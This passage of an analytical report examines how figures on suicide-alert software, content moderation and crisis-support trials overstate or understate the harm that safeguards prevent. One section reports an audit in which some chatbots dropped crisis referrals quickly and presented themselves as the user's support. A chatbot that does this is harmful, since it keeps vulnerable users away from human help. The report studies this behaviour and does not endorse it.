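These results are encouraging, but they have two large limitations. Burke and colleagues left out parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, which removed most of the obvious false alarms. They also asked only the parents, and the teenagers whose messages were read may see the outcome differently. The 32% is still valuable because it begins to show what would have happened without the alerts. Even among alerts that worried a parent, about two-thirds concerned a danger the parent already knew about.

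### Facebook's welfare checks

In November 2017, Facebook widely launched its software for finding posts and live videos in which someone may be expressing suicidal thoughts. Facebook disclosed few technical details, but according to Fortune (2017), one clue was a comment from another user such as "Are you ok?" or "Can I help?". This signal is clever because friends can often tell a joke from a cry for help better than an algorithm can. But in many of these cases somebody had already noticed, so the person might have received help without Facebook.

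A trained employee then reviews the post, just as if a friend had reported it. Software moves the most worrying reports to the front of the reviewers' queue. If the author seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them a helpline number and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may contact the local authorities, who send someone to check on them.

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) mentions more than 100 checks in a month. Facebook (2018) put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis, spoke of 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day. Either the pace rose steeply that autumn or the two totals measured different things.

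Davis cited the 3,500 calls to the emergency services as a sign of "how well the technology is working". Advisory Board (2019) reported that Mark Zuckerberg went further, saying Facebook had helped responders reach around 3,500 people "who needed help". But the number of calls does not show how many of these people needed help, because it would include any false alarms, such as calls about posts that quoted song lyrics.

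Facebook released these counts without saying what the responders found. The only outside check among these sources comes from *The New York Times*. According to Advisory Board, the newspaper obtained four police reports and concluded that the programme did not always work as intended. Four cases out of thousands can show that mistakes happen, but are too few to estimate how often.

The system still exists and now also covers Instagram. Meta's description of it, *Suicide prevention*, says that welfare checks "have saved lives". With so many checks, that is very likely true of at least one. In 2018 the system did not operate in the European Union, where, according to Facebook, data protection law restricts the collection of health details. Comparing suicide rates inside and outside the EU would not show whether the system prevented suicides, because the effect would be too small to detect.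 Among two billion people, roughly Facebook's audience at the time, we would expect about 178,000 suicides a year, so even 3,500 prevented deaths would be only 2% of the total.

### From alerts to lives saved

Several unknown quantities separate the number of alerts that somebody acted on from the number of lives saved:

*lives saved = alerts acted on × share of people in danger × chance that they would otherwise have died × share of those deaths that the response prevented*

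If all 3,500 people whom Facebook reported were at high risk in the clinical sense, 3 or 4% of them, or 105 to 140 people, would have died within a couple of years without the checks. If the checks prevented a third of those deaths, they saved 35 to 47 people, about one for every 85 checks. The true number could be several times higher, because someone in the middle of a suicide attempt is in much greater danger than a typical high-risk patient. It could also be close to zero if most of the calls were mistakes. Any deaths that the checks caused would have to be subtracted from the total.

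Gaggle's published count of lives saved is hard to believe. The digital rights group EFF notes that Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students between 2018 and 2023, by a measure Gaggle designed itself. That is roughly 1,000 a year, or between 16 and 19 per 100,000 of the 6 million students it now monitors. The rate would be higher still if Gaggle had fewer students in those years. The world's suicide rate for all ages is 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, and schoolchildren die by suicide less often than adults. Unless Gaggle's students were several times as likely to die by suicide as other children, most of the 5,790 cannot be prevented deaths. They are probably children who seemed to be in serious danger when someone stepped in, and these cases are worth counting but shouldn't be called lives saved.

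Schools could measure most of the missing quantities by keeping better records. For each alert, a district could record whether any adult already knew about the problem, what staff did, whether the police came, whether the school punished the student, and how the student was doing six months later. After every known suicide attempt, it could check whether the software had flagged the student beforehand, so that its records would show misses as well as false alarms. Estimating the deaths prevented would also require a comparison with similar unmonitored students. RAND recommended in 2023 that districts track what happens to students after alerts and that companies share their data for evaluation, according to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*.

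Outsiders have struggled to get even basic records. The students suing the Lawrence school district also asked it for documents, and in June 2026 a federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to respond (*Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, Lawrence Journal-World, 2026). The district must pay more than $113,000 in legal fees, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). The main lawsuit, over whether the monitoring is constitutional, continues.

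### Whether one saved child outweighs the false alarms

Defenders of monitoring argue that saving a child's life justifies a great many mistakes. Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, said that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". On Lawrence's figures, the trade would be about 800 non-issues in ten months. If monitoring saved one child's life in that time, and each non-issue meant an awkward ten minutes with a counsellor for a student, nearly everyone would accept the trade. Some staff see a benefit even in false alarms. A counsellor in Vancouver said they let her get to know students she hadn't met.

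The argument is weaker when a false alarm leads to an arrest, and it also depends on the assumption that the child would have died without the software. The money spent on monitoring could instead be spent on other ways to save children. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, about the cost of employing one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, points out that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors to respond to the alerts.

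Lost trust is harder to weigh, because it can also lead to deaths. If monitoring leads one suicidal student to a counsellor and frightens another out of searching for a helpline, the school will hear only about the first. When Durham tried Gaggle, most staff said in surveys that it was helpful. But the school board dropped it in 2023, after hearing about the outed student and about another whose teacher had promised to keep an assignment confidential, not knowing that Gaggle was reading it. The staff and the critics may both have been right about the effects they could see.

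Much of the harm comes from how schools respond to alerts, which they can change without giving up the software. The RAND researchers heard of a school that suspended a student in a mental health crisis instead of sending them to a counsellor. They also found that many schools automatically forward suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are on duty. An alert record like Lawrence's can justify talking to each flagged student, but hardly sending the police. Police visits to people in a mental health crisis sometimes turn violent, and the researchers think the risk is greatest for young people of colour. Nobody knows how often this happens after a software alert, because nobody records how the visits end. Paying a counsellor to be on call at weekends would avoid many of those visits and would probably help more of the students who are in danger.

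## How social media companies count what their moderation misses

Social media companies began publishing figures about their safeguards years before chatbot companies did, so they have had longer to learn which figures are misleading. The most obvious figure, the number of posts removed, is nearly useless on its own. If Facebook removes twice as many posts about self-harm as it did last year, its software may have improved, or its users may have posted twice as many. Single scandals are no better as a guide, so Facebook began estimating how much banned content its users still see after removals.

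### Sampling what people see

In content moderation, prevalence usually means the share of *views* that go to banned content. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is also a prevalence, but it is a share of users. Facebook counts views because a post does harm when people see it. In *Hard Questions* (2018), it reasoned that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes.

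Facebook (2019) compares the method to testing the air for pollution. The company draws a random sample of views and counts how many show content that breaks its rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. The estimate covers every kind of miss, including posts that nobody reported, that a reviewer misjudged or that the company removed too late.

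If *n* is the number of views in the sample and *p* is the share that break the rules, then

*margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Suppose reviewers label 100,000 random views and find hate speech in 50. The estimated prevalence is 0.05%, with a margin of error of 0.014 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 0.036% and 0.064%. If the next quarter's sample contains only 40 such views, the company can't yet say that hate speech has fallen. To shrink the margin to 0.005 points, it would have to label about 770,000 views. At half a minute each, that would take about 6,400 hours, most of it spent on views that contain no hate speech.

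*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper system. It takes a weighted sample, like the one an auditor could use for chatbot conversations, and uses a machine-learning model to pick out the risky views to sample more heavily. Suppose the model marks 1% of views as risky, and those views contain 80% of the hate speech. If a sixth of the 100,000 labels go to risky views, the margin of error falls from 0.014 percentage points to about 0.007. Sampling all views equally would take three and a half times as many labels to reach the same margin.

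The margin of error covers only chance variation in which samples are drawn. As with OpenAI's estimate of users in danger, small labelling errors can badly distort a figure this low, and changes in labelling have moved Facebook's published figures more than once. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta, as the company has been called since 2021, attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label the samples.

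For suicide and self-injury posts, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) gives only an upper limit of 0.05% of views. By the rule of three, a company could support that limit by finding no such posts in a random sample of 6,000 views. The true figure could be just under 0.05% or a hundred times lower, and it could rise tenfold without changing the published limit.

A tiny share can still be an enormous number of posts. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against hate, estimated in 2020 that daily Facebook users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*).

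### Why the proactive rate can rise while more gets through

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave Congress a more flattering figure in 2020. He testified that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. This was the *proactive rate*, which Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines as

*content removed or otherwise acted on before any user reported it ÷ all content acted on*

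Posts that the company never found appear nowhere in this formula. Suppose a platform has 10,000 hateful posts a year, and in the second year it makes its report button harder to find:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that software found and removed | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Posts removed after a user's report | 2,000 | 100 |
| Proactive rate | 50% | 95% |
| Posts missed | 6,000 | 8,000 |

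The software got slightly worse and the platform missed a third more posts, yet the proactive rate nearly doubled. The rate can also jump for reasons unrelated to hate speech or the software. In Meta's example, spammers share ten million posts with the same link, and the company catches them all at once.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal documents in which researchers estimated that the company removed less than 5% of hate speech. Gizmodo cites internal estimates that automated systems removed posts accounting for 3 to 5% of the views of hate speech, and 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. *Facebook Hides Its Hate Speech Problem*, an essay on the leak, argues that the public needs to know this "takedown rate" and that Facebook tried to keep it secret.

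Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen (2021), replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the critics were using the wrong measure. He conceded that the proactive rate, which had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted people to judge Facebook by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. He added that Facebook removes a post only when it is confident the post is hate speech, and shows doubtful posts to fewer people instead.

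Both sides could be right. If removals prevented only 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without the removals would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%. The low figure would then be mostly due to Facebook's other measures, or to the fact that most people don't post hate speech. Prevalence is a good measure of what users see, but it doesn't show what they would have seen without moderation.

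### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) says the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. Politicians and analysts accused the platforms of being too slow, according to DW's *New Zealand's Ardern wants answers from Facebook*.

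Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) argues that much of the commentary confused the live broadcast with the recordings that spread afterwards. Facebook's results on the two were very different.

Facebook missed the live broadcast of the New Zealand terrorist attack. Rosen (2019) wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that fewer than 200 people watched it live and that nobody reported it during that time. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The original video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it, after police contacted the company.

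Rosen explained that the software needs thousands of examples to learn from, and that such attacks are rare. A detector sensitive enough to catch this one might also flag thousands of videos of shooting games, and reviewers working through those could miss a real attack. This base-rate problem is a fair excuse for the software, but Facebook has less of an excuse for how it handled reports. It prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if the user chose suicide as the reason. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose another reason, so the report went through a different procedure.

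Of the copies Facebook removed that day, it blocked about 80% before anyone could see them. That is a respectable result against people who kept uploading edited versions to defeat the software, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants. But like the proactive rate, the 80% leaves out copies that Facebook didn't find that day. VICE News (2019) reported that some were still up in November. The figure of 1.2 million blocked copies is also hard to interpret. Someone who tried to upload the video fifty times would count as fifty blocked copies, but would presumably have stopped after one successful upload.

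About 300,000 copies got onto Facebook before it removed them. Just Security asked how long those copies had stayed up and how much users had engaged with them. Those figures would be a far better guide to the harm than the number of copies.

The video would barely have changed prevalence. If each of the 300,000 copies had 100 views, the total would be 30 million. If two billion people each see 200 posts a day, Facebook has 36 trillion views in a quarter, so the video would have raised prevalence by less than 0.0001 percentage points. A measure designed to keep single scandals from dominating the picture will also make a massacre too small to notice. For rare and extreme content, a company needs to publish the views and time to removal for each incident.

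Facebook's thoroughness also produced false alarms. By the end of September it had removed more than 4.5 million items about the attack, 97% of them before any user reported them, according to RNZ's *4.5m Christchurch mosque attacks related pieces of content removed from Facebook* (2019). The removed items included news organisations' non-graphic accounts of the attack, which Facebook's rules would normally allow.

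### A father reported over medical photos

False alarms rarely make the news, but one that did was as vivid as most misses. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes Mark, a father in San Francisco whose young son had a painful groin infection in February 2021. Mark photographed it, and a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him to the national clearinghouse for such material.

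Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, so he couldn't get the security codes he needed for other accounts. The police obtained everything Google held on him and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble telling him so because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. A father in Houston had a similar experience, starting one day later.

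The reporter saw Mark's photos and thought the decision to flag them was understandable. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in them, and that it had later found an older family video it also considered a problem. Keeping the account closed after the police had cleared him is harder to defend, because by then Google had far better evidence than it had started with.

The case also shows that false alarms can be counted as successes. The clearinghouse reported that it alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. According to The New York Times, that number included the two fathers' sons.

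Google made over 600,000 reports that year and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If 1% of the closures were mistakes, about 2,700 people were in Mark's position. EFF suspects that hundreds or thousands were, but nobody outside Google can check. EFF also cites LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to European authorities in half a year but confirmed abuse material in only 31 after manual review. That would be a precision of 41%, but the sample is too small and too different to apply to Google.

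Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father got his account back. A mother in Colorado got hers back after four months, when the newspaper brought her case to Google's attention. Publicity can correct a mistake, but mainly for people whom a journalist happens to find. Still, these stories alone don't justify loosening the software. Google built it to recognise pictures that aren't in any database yet, so that the authorities can find children whom nobody has identified.

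### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would accept more misses in return for fewer wrongful removals. It would keep searching for illegal and highly dangerous content but rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It switched off some of its least accurate automated systems and raised the confidence threshold for the others.

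Meta says it halved its moderation mistakes in the United States within a quarter, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a cut of more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, and Social Media Today object that a company will make fewer mistakes if it removes fewer posts. If it removes a million posts and 15% are harmless, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it then removes half a million and 15% are still harmless, it makes 75,000, even though its judgement is no better.

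To tell whether Meta made fewer mistakes because it became more accurate or because it removed fewer posts, we need its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts them at about 91% and 92%. This is a modest improvement on the 80 to 90% implied for December 2024. If the American error rate fell from 15% to 10%, for example, a 75% drop in mistakes would also require Meta to remove over 60% fewer posts. So the critics are probably right that much of the drop came from removing fewer posts, unless Meta's accuracy improved far more in the United States than elsewhere.

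Fewer wrongful removals are still a benefit to the people who posted, whatever the cause. The cost should show up in prevalence. For most kinds of content Meta reports little change, but violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
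| Spring 2025 | Higher again | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The measured share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Each explanation is plausible, so an outsider can't tell how much of the rise comes from the change of policy. Meta could find out cheaply by having its current reviewers relabel a sample of views from late 2024. If they found violent content in 0.15% of those views, most of the apparent rise would come from stricter labelling.

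Bullying is even harder to track. Its prevalence on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. But according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), Facebook's first published figure for bullying counted only cases the company could recognise without further information such as a user's report. If Facebook still uses that method, the figure omits insults that only the victim would understand, and victims now have to do more of the reporting.

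The rules also changed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Zuckerberg had rolled back the company's hate speech policies. When a company permits something it used to ban, the prevalence of banned content falls even if users see the same posts as before.

Meta announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it has begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. AI can label far more views than people can, which narrows the margin of error. But Meta also uses AI to find and remove content, and similar models may miss the same posts in both jobs. People should therefore keep labelling part of the sample.

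### Outside checks and the Digital Services Act

Nearly all these figures come from the company they describe. Early on, Facebook invited a group of outside experts to review its methods, and they broadly agreed with them. The accounting firm EY later examined its figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY's job was to check the company's controls and whether it calculated the metrics accurately. An auditor can confirm that a proactive rate of 97% was calculated accurately without judging whether the proactive rate matters.

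The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. This goes further than Meta's worldwide averages, but the Act does not specify what counts as an error rate. Wei (2023) found several ways a platform could report its recall, or sensitivity, and still comply.

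A platform's moderation can look much better or worse depending on which figure the company reports. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its software removes 600 of those and 100 harmless ones, and users successfully appeal 20 of the wrong removals. The company could say that users overturned 2.9% of its removals, that 14% of its removals were wrong, or that it judged 0.05% of all posts wrongly. It could also say that it missed 40% of the banned posts, but it probably won't if it can choose which figure to report.

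Expense is a weak reason for leaving out recall, the share of violating posts that moderation catches. Wei showed in simulations that a platform can estimate recall efficiently by using a classifier to divide posts into groups and sampling from each. He also tried one version of the calculation on part of Reddit, and he wants lawmakers to specify which version they mean.

Even the simpler numbers in these reports can be hard to interpret. Meta (2024) warns that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of other services in its report on Facebook. In 2026, Social Media Today wrote, citing Meta's European figures, that user reports of bullying on Facebook had fallen by about 30% in half a year, while Meta's EU moderation staff had shrunk from about 7,700 to 5,900. Users may have seen less bullying or stopped expecting anyone to act on their reports.

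### Which errors to make, and who bears them

Better figures would not settle how many errors are too many, which the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues is the real subject of content moderation. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how platforms moved away from treating each post as a matter of individual right. They began to weigh speech against other interests and to accept that a system making millions of decisions will get some wrong. Regulators should therefore ask what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error a platform should prefer.

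On this view, Meta's 2025 change was an ordinary choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. As with helpline messages and police visits, the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A company should tolerate many more false alarms to catch pictures of child abuse than to catch rude jokes, provided it corrects them quickly. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, concludes that the law should focus on the decisions companies make before any particular case arises, because correcting errors one at a time can't govern a system of this size.

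*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, objects that Douek caricatures earlier scholarship and that individual cases remain an essential part of the system. The Christchurch case supports the reply. By going through the history of one video, Facebook learned that it was fast-tracking only reports about suicide, which no random sample of views would have revealed. The public learned from Mark's case that Google would not reopen an account even after the police had found no crime. Both are upstream decisions of the kind Douek wants regulators to examine, so studying systems and studying individual cases depend on each other more than the debate suggests.

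Averages can also hide which users the errors affect most. Suppose 90% of a platform's views come from countries where the prevalence of hate speech is 0.03%, and the other 10% from countries where it is 0.23%. The average is 0.05%. If the company halves prevalence in the first group and lets it rise to 0.30% in the second, the average falls to about 0.044%, and the company can report progress.

Facebook's moderation may have missed more in some countries than in others. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) reported from leaked company documents that 87% of Facebook's budget against misinformation went to the United States, which had about 10% of its daily users. TIME found in the same documents that hate speech and disinformation were much worse in developing countries. False alarms are uneven too. When Meta announced changes to its moderation in January 2025, EFF pointed to reports that the company's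 mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

Averaging over views can hide differences between individuals as well as between countries. A thousand views of posts about self-harm add the same amount to prevalence whether a thousand people see one each or a single depressed teenager sees them all in a week, though the teenager is probably in much more danger. Companies that log every view could publish how many users saw more than, say, fifty such posts in a month. For suicide, that number would be more useful than a more precise average.

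## Trials and natural experiments that estimate harm prevented

Trials and natural experiments try to estimate what would have happened without a safeguard, which prevalence figures and alert records can't show. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the safeguard at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably its effect. In a natural experiment, a new law or a technical failure determines who gets the safeguard, and researchers have to argue that the two groups would otherwise have fared the same.

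### The chain from detection to survival

For a chatbot's safeguard to prevent a suicide, several steps must succeed in order. The system must detect the danger, and the chatbot must reply in a way that makes the user more willing to get help. The user must then contact a helpline or another person, get help that does some good, and survive when they would otherwise have died.

Most studies measure only one of these links. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbots' replies. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) measured whether people went on to use a crisis service, as did a later Dutch trial. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues,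 2022) counted self-harm and deaths but did not measure the intermediate links.

### When the user declines help

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Current chatbots do very well by that standard. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, and in every conversation the chatbot recommended contacting outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then declined up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

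After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five available comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending it sooner.

Dropping the referral sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it almost every time, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. A real person who has turned down a phone number nine times might close the app, which the scripted user could not do. But the chatbots that dropped the referral early were more likely to present themselves as the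 user's support, and someone who accepts that offer may never tell another person. Since no real users took part, we can't tell from the audit which approach gets more people to help.

Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping them from getting it. Researchers have tested that question on real people.

### A prompt to use a crisis service

Koko was an app on which people, mostly young adults, posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see things differently. In August and September 2017, it randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Classifiers flagged 1,580 of these users for a post that suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the doubtful cases. All the flagged users saw a list of crisis services.

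Koko also asked the flagged users in the treatment group how likely they were to use one of the services. Those who answered "not likely" could pick a reason and read a short reply to it. The most common reason was that they just wanted to chat, and 43% didn't want anyone to call the police. Those users could read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Users typically began Koko's follow-up survey about eleven hours after seeing the list. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service, a relative increase of 23% (uncertainty range 3% to 46%). But only 652 of the 1,580 flagged users answered. If we count everyone else as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23 flagged.

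The result is fragile because it rests on 159 people in one group and 130 in the other. The difference would disappear if, among the users who never answered, 30% of those in the treatment group and 37% of those in the control group had used a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues corrected statistically for the missing answers and got nearly the same result, but such a correction can only use what they already knew about the people who didn't answer. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

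The answers may be unreliable. About 41% of the users who had told Koko they weren't in crisis later said they had used a crisis service. The researchers infer that some of these users had been hiding a crisis. Some people may have counted opening a link as trying a service, in which case the figures for both groups are too high.

The trial also gives a rare estimate of a classifier's precision outside its test sample. In the sample, Koko's classifiers had 90% precision, 64% sensitivity and 98% specificity. But crises were probably about three times as common in the sample as among the app's users, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, I would expect a precision of about 65 to 80% in the app. Among flagged users, 65.5% agreed that they were in crisis.

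Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, ran a similar trial on the website of the Dutch national helpline and found no such benefit. They randomised 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to make contact, and 772 finished. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The treatment group then read a reply to that reason, while the control group read general advice. At the end, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group clicked through to the helpline. These results are consistent with a gain of up to about four percentage points, but not with the nine that Koko's respondents reported.

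The trials may conflict because Koko questioned only its treatment group about using the services, while the Dutch researchers asked both groups for their reasons. Perhaps the question helps and the information that follows adds little. The final choice between a helpline button and an exit button may have helped too. About a third of each Dutch group clicked through, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. But the people in the trial had volunteered for a study, and the researchers did not test the buttons separately.

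The Dutch treatment group did rate themselves more likely to contact the helpline later. So two surrogate outcomes, measured on the same people within minutes of each other, gave different results. A company that ran this trial could truthfully announce that its message made people more willing to seek help, without mentioning that it didn't increase the number who sought it.

Even a call to a helpline doesn't show that a death was prevented. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes a study by Gould and colleagues of people who had called an American helpline in a crisis. Of those referred to mental health care, 44% went on to use it. If Koko's extra users of crisis services entered care at the same rate, the prompt would bring roughly two more people into care for every 100 it flagged. We don't know whether that care would lengthen their lives.

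### An online course and more self-harm

Offering extra help can do harm. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues tested two kinds of extra help on patients at four American health systems who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. All the patients kept their usual care.

One group was also offered care management, in which a clinician checked on their risk by online message and helped arrange follow-up appointments. Another was offered a coach-supported online course in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing. The skills came from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves.

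| Group | Patients | Harmed themselves within 18 months | Risk relative to usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care only | 6,187 | 162 | 1 |
| Offered care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Offered the online course | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Care management made no clear difference, and the patients offered the course had a 29% higher risk of self-harm. This is moderate evidence that the course did harm, since the range for that increase starts just above zero. Stricter and looser definitions of self-harm also gave increases, but chance could explain them. In the trial, 45 patients died by self-harm, far too few to compare deaths between the groups.

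The reason for the increase is unclear. According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, the researchers found a higher risk among patients who engaged only briefly, and suggested that the limited help had discouraged some of them further. That is plausible, but patients chose when to stop, and those who were getting worse may have stopped sooner. The Mental Elf also doubts that four skills taken from a full course of therapy would work on their own.

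Thirty-nine percent of the patients offered the course took part, compared with 31% of those offered care management. A health system that judged the two programmes by initial uptake would have chosen the course, which had the worse self-harm results.

Breathing and mindfulness exercises, sent cheaply to large numbers of people, are close to what a chatbot can offer. The trial shows that an exercise can come from a proven therapy and still fail to help, but it doesn't show that the grounding exercises ChatGPT may suggest are harmful. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that everyone in the trial had access to specialist care, which many chatbot users don't have. According to Psychiatric News (2022), the researchers said their findings were no argument against looking for and responding to suicide risk.

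Trials of chatbots will have the same difficulty if they measure only surrogate outcomes. Pinna et al. (2026) list a trial registration for Safespace, a generative AI chatbot for mental health, but their paper reports usage and engagement, and the online course would also have scored reasonably well on usage.

### Germany's hate speech law and attacks on refugees

Some of the best evidence on content moderation comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which threatened large social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. The law took effect in October 2017, and the penalties began in January 2018. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) investigated whether the law reduced attacks on refugees. A German foundation recorded more than 10,000 such incidents between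 2016 and 2020.

*Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) had already given some reason to think that moderation could matter. It used Facebook and internet outages as a natural experiment, and its results suggested that social media helped anti-refugee violence spread.

Because the attacks had peaked in early 2016, comparing the years before and after the law would overstate its effect, so the researchers compared towns. The far-right party AfD had the largest Facebook following of any German party, and its page had become an important channel for anti-refugee content. Stricter moderation should therefore have made the most difference in towns where many people followed the page.

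Suppose attacks fell from 100 to 60 in towns with many AfD followers, and from 100 to 70 in towns with few. A *difference-in-differences* analysis attributes only the extra 10 to the law. Using real data, Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law reduced attacks by a further 1% for each standard deviation by which a town's AfD followers per head exceeded the average.

The true effect may be larger than 1%. That figure comes from reading a change in a transformed count of attacks as a percentage, which is accurate only when the counts are fairly large. But before the law, at least 85% of towns' quarterly counts were zero. The transformed count fell by an estimated 0.009 from an average of 0.12, which is closer to 7 or 8%.

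Both figures depend on the assumption that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same course in both kinds of town. They had done so from the start of 2016 until the law took effect, which gives the assumption some support. The main rival explanations are the end of the refugee crisis and the federal election of 2017. The researchers reply that either event should also have reduced attacks in towns with many AfD *voters*, where attacks in fact rose relative to other towns. This is a good answer to explanations that apply to the far right in general, but a weaker one to explanations that apply only to the far right online. For example, if Facebook had changed its news feed for other reasons in the same months, the effect could look the same as the law's.

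How the law might have prevented attacks is less certain. The estimated fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and the researchers suggest that moderation made group attacks harder to organise. But they could identify the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Group attacks were also more common to begin with, so the proportional fall may have been no larger than for attacks by one person. The researchers found no sign that social media users' attitudes to refugees had improved.

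To estimate how many attacks the law prevented across Germany, the researchers built a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Germany's record of hate crimes before the law. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. Comparing towns can't give a national total, because any effect that all towns shared cancels out. The synthetic comparison estimates harm prevented directly, but it holds only if the mix would have kept matching Germany for years without the law.

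The figure of 250 also measures only the law's benefit. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full judgement of the law would have to include any damage to free speech, which is harder to measure. If platforms removed lawful posts to avoid fines, the crime figures do not include those false alarms.

### Thirty people who said Replika stopped them

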